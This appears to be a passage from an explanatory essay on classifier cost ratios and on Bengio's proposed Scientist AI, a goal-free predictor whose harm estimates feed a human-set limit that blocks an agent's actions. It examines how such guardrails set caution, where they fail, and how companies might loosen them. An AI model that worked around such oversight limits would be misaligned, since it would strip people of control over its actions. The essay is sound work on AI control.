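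Classifier A is better if missing a harmful post is more than about 1.4 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, and Classifier B is better otherwise. A policy could tell the model to flag doubtful cases, but nobody knows in advance what cost ratio that instruction will produce. The company can find out by running both versions of the policy on the same labelled posts and counting the errors.

A company can easily change the threshold of an older classifier that outputs a calibrated score, but the classifier's policy is hard to change. To change both easily, the company would need a model that reads the policy and reports a calibrated probability that a post breaks it. It would have to check the calibration again after each major policy change, because a model may judge one rule well and another badly.

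### A predictor with a separate limit on harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a similar separation for much more powerful systems. He wants to build a predictor that, unlike today's AI agents, has no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this kind of system Scientist AI and presents it as a potentially safer alternative to building superintelligent agents.

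The limit works like the clinic's threshold. Blocking every action with at least a 1% chance of harm means treating allowing a harmful action as 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. People could debate that ratio and change it without retraining the predictor.

The probability of harm is difficult to estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) compares the predictor to a committee whose members each hold a different theory of how the world works. Suppose three theories give an action a 0.1%, a 0.5% and a 20% chance of causing harm. With equal weights, the average is 6.9%, so a 10% limit would allow the action, even though the third theory may be true. Using the highest estimate would block the action. It also guarantees that the true risk is no greater than the estimate, provided that one of the theories is correct.

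This caution also raises the effective cost ratio. A limit of 10% implies a ratio of 9, but blocking an action with an average risk of 6.9% makes sense only at a ratio of about 13.6 or more. Judging how cautious the system is would therefore require knowing which theories it considers, as well as the published limit. Bengio and colleagues look for less extreme bounds that give more weight to theories that fit the data, but calculating them would require enough computing power to approximate the probabilities of all those theories.

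*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses two limits. Under the first, the system withholds any prediction whose release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with staying silent. The second applies to the remaining risk from the whole system over time. The first limit has to be strict enough to allow for errors in the predictor, and the paper's theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that violates the second.

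Log-odds are convenient for proofs but can be misleading as a measure of harm. If the first limit allows the odds to double, the probability can rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, but also from 20% to 33%. The second increase adds more than 100 times as much expected harm. Someone who set this limit with rare disasters in mind might be surprised by how much it allows when the probability is already high.

Withholding a prediction can also do harm, for example if a hospital needs it to treat a patient. The 2026 paper says that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a system that acts needs a safe default for when the guardrail blocks its plan. This amounts to asking for the other half of the cost matrix, the harm of doing nothing, which a limit on harmful actions alone doesn't account for.

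The proposal so far rests mainly on mathematics, and its most important assumption is hard to test. A clinic can check its predictions against the patients who turn out to be ill, but nobody can check in the same way whether a predictor's one-in-a-million estimates of catastrophe are calibrated. Even 3,000 similar actions without harm would only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per action was below about 0.1%. People also have to specify which events count as harm, and the predictor won't warn of any they leave out.

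A sceptic could add that companies want agents to get work done, so a guardrail that often blocks them will be unpopular. A company can easily tighten a limit outside the model after an accident, but it can loosen the limit just as easily under commercial pressure. Keeping the limit separate from the model would protect the public only if someone outside the company could see the limit and object when it changed.
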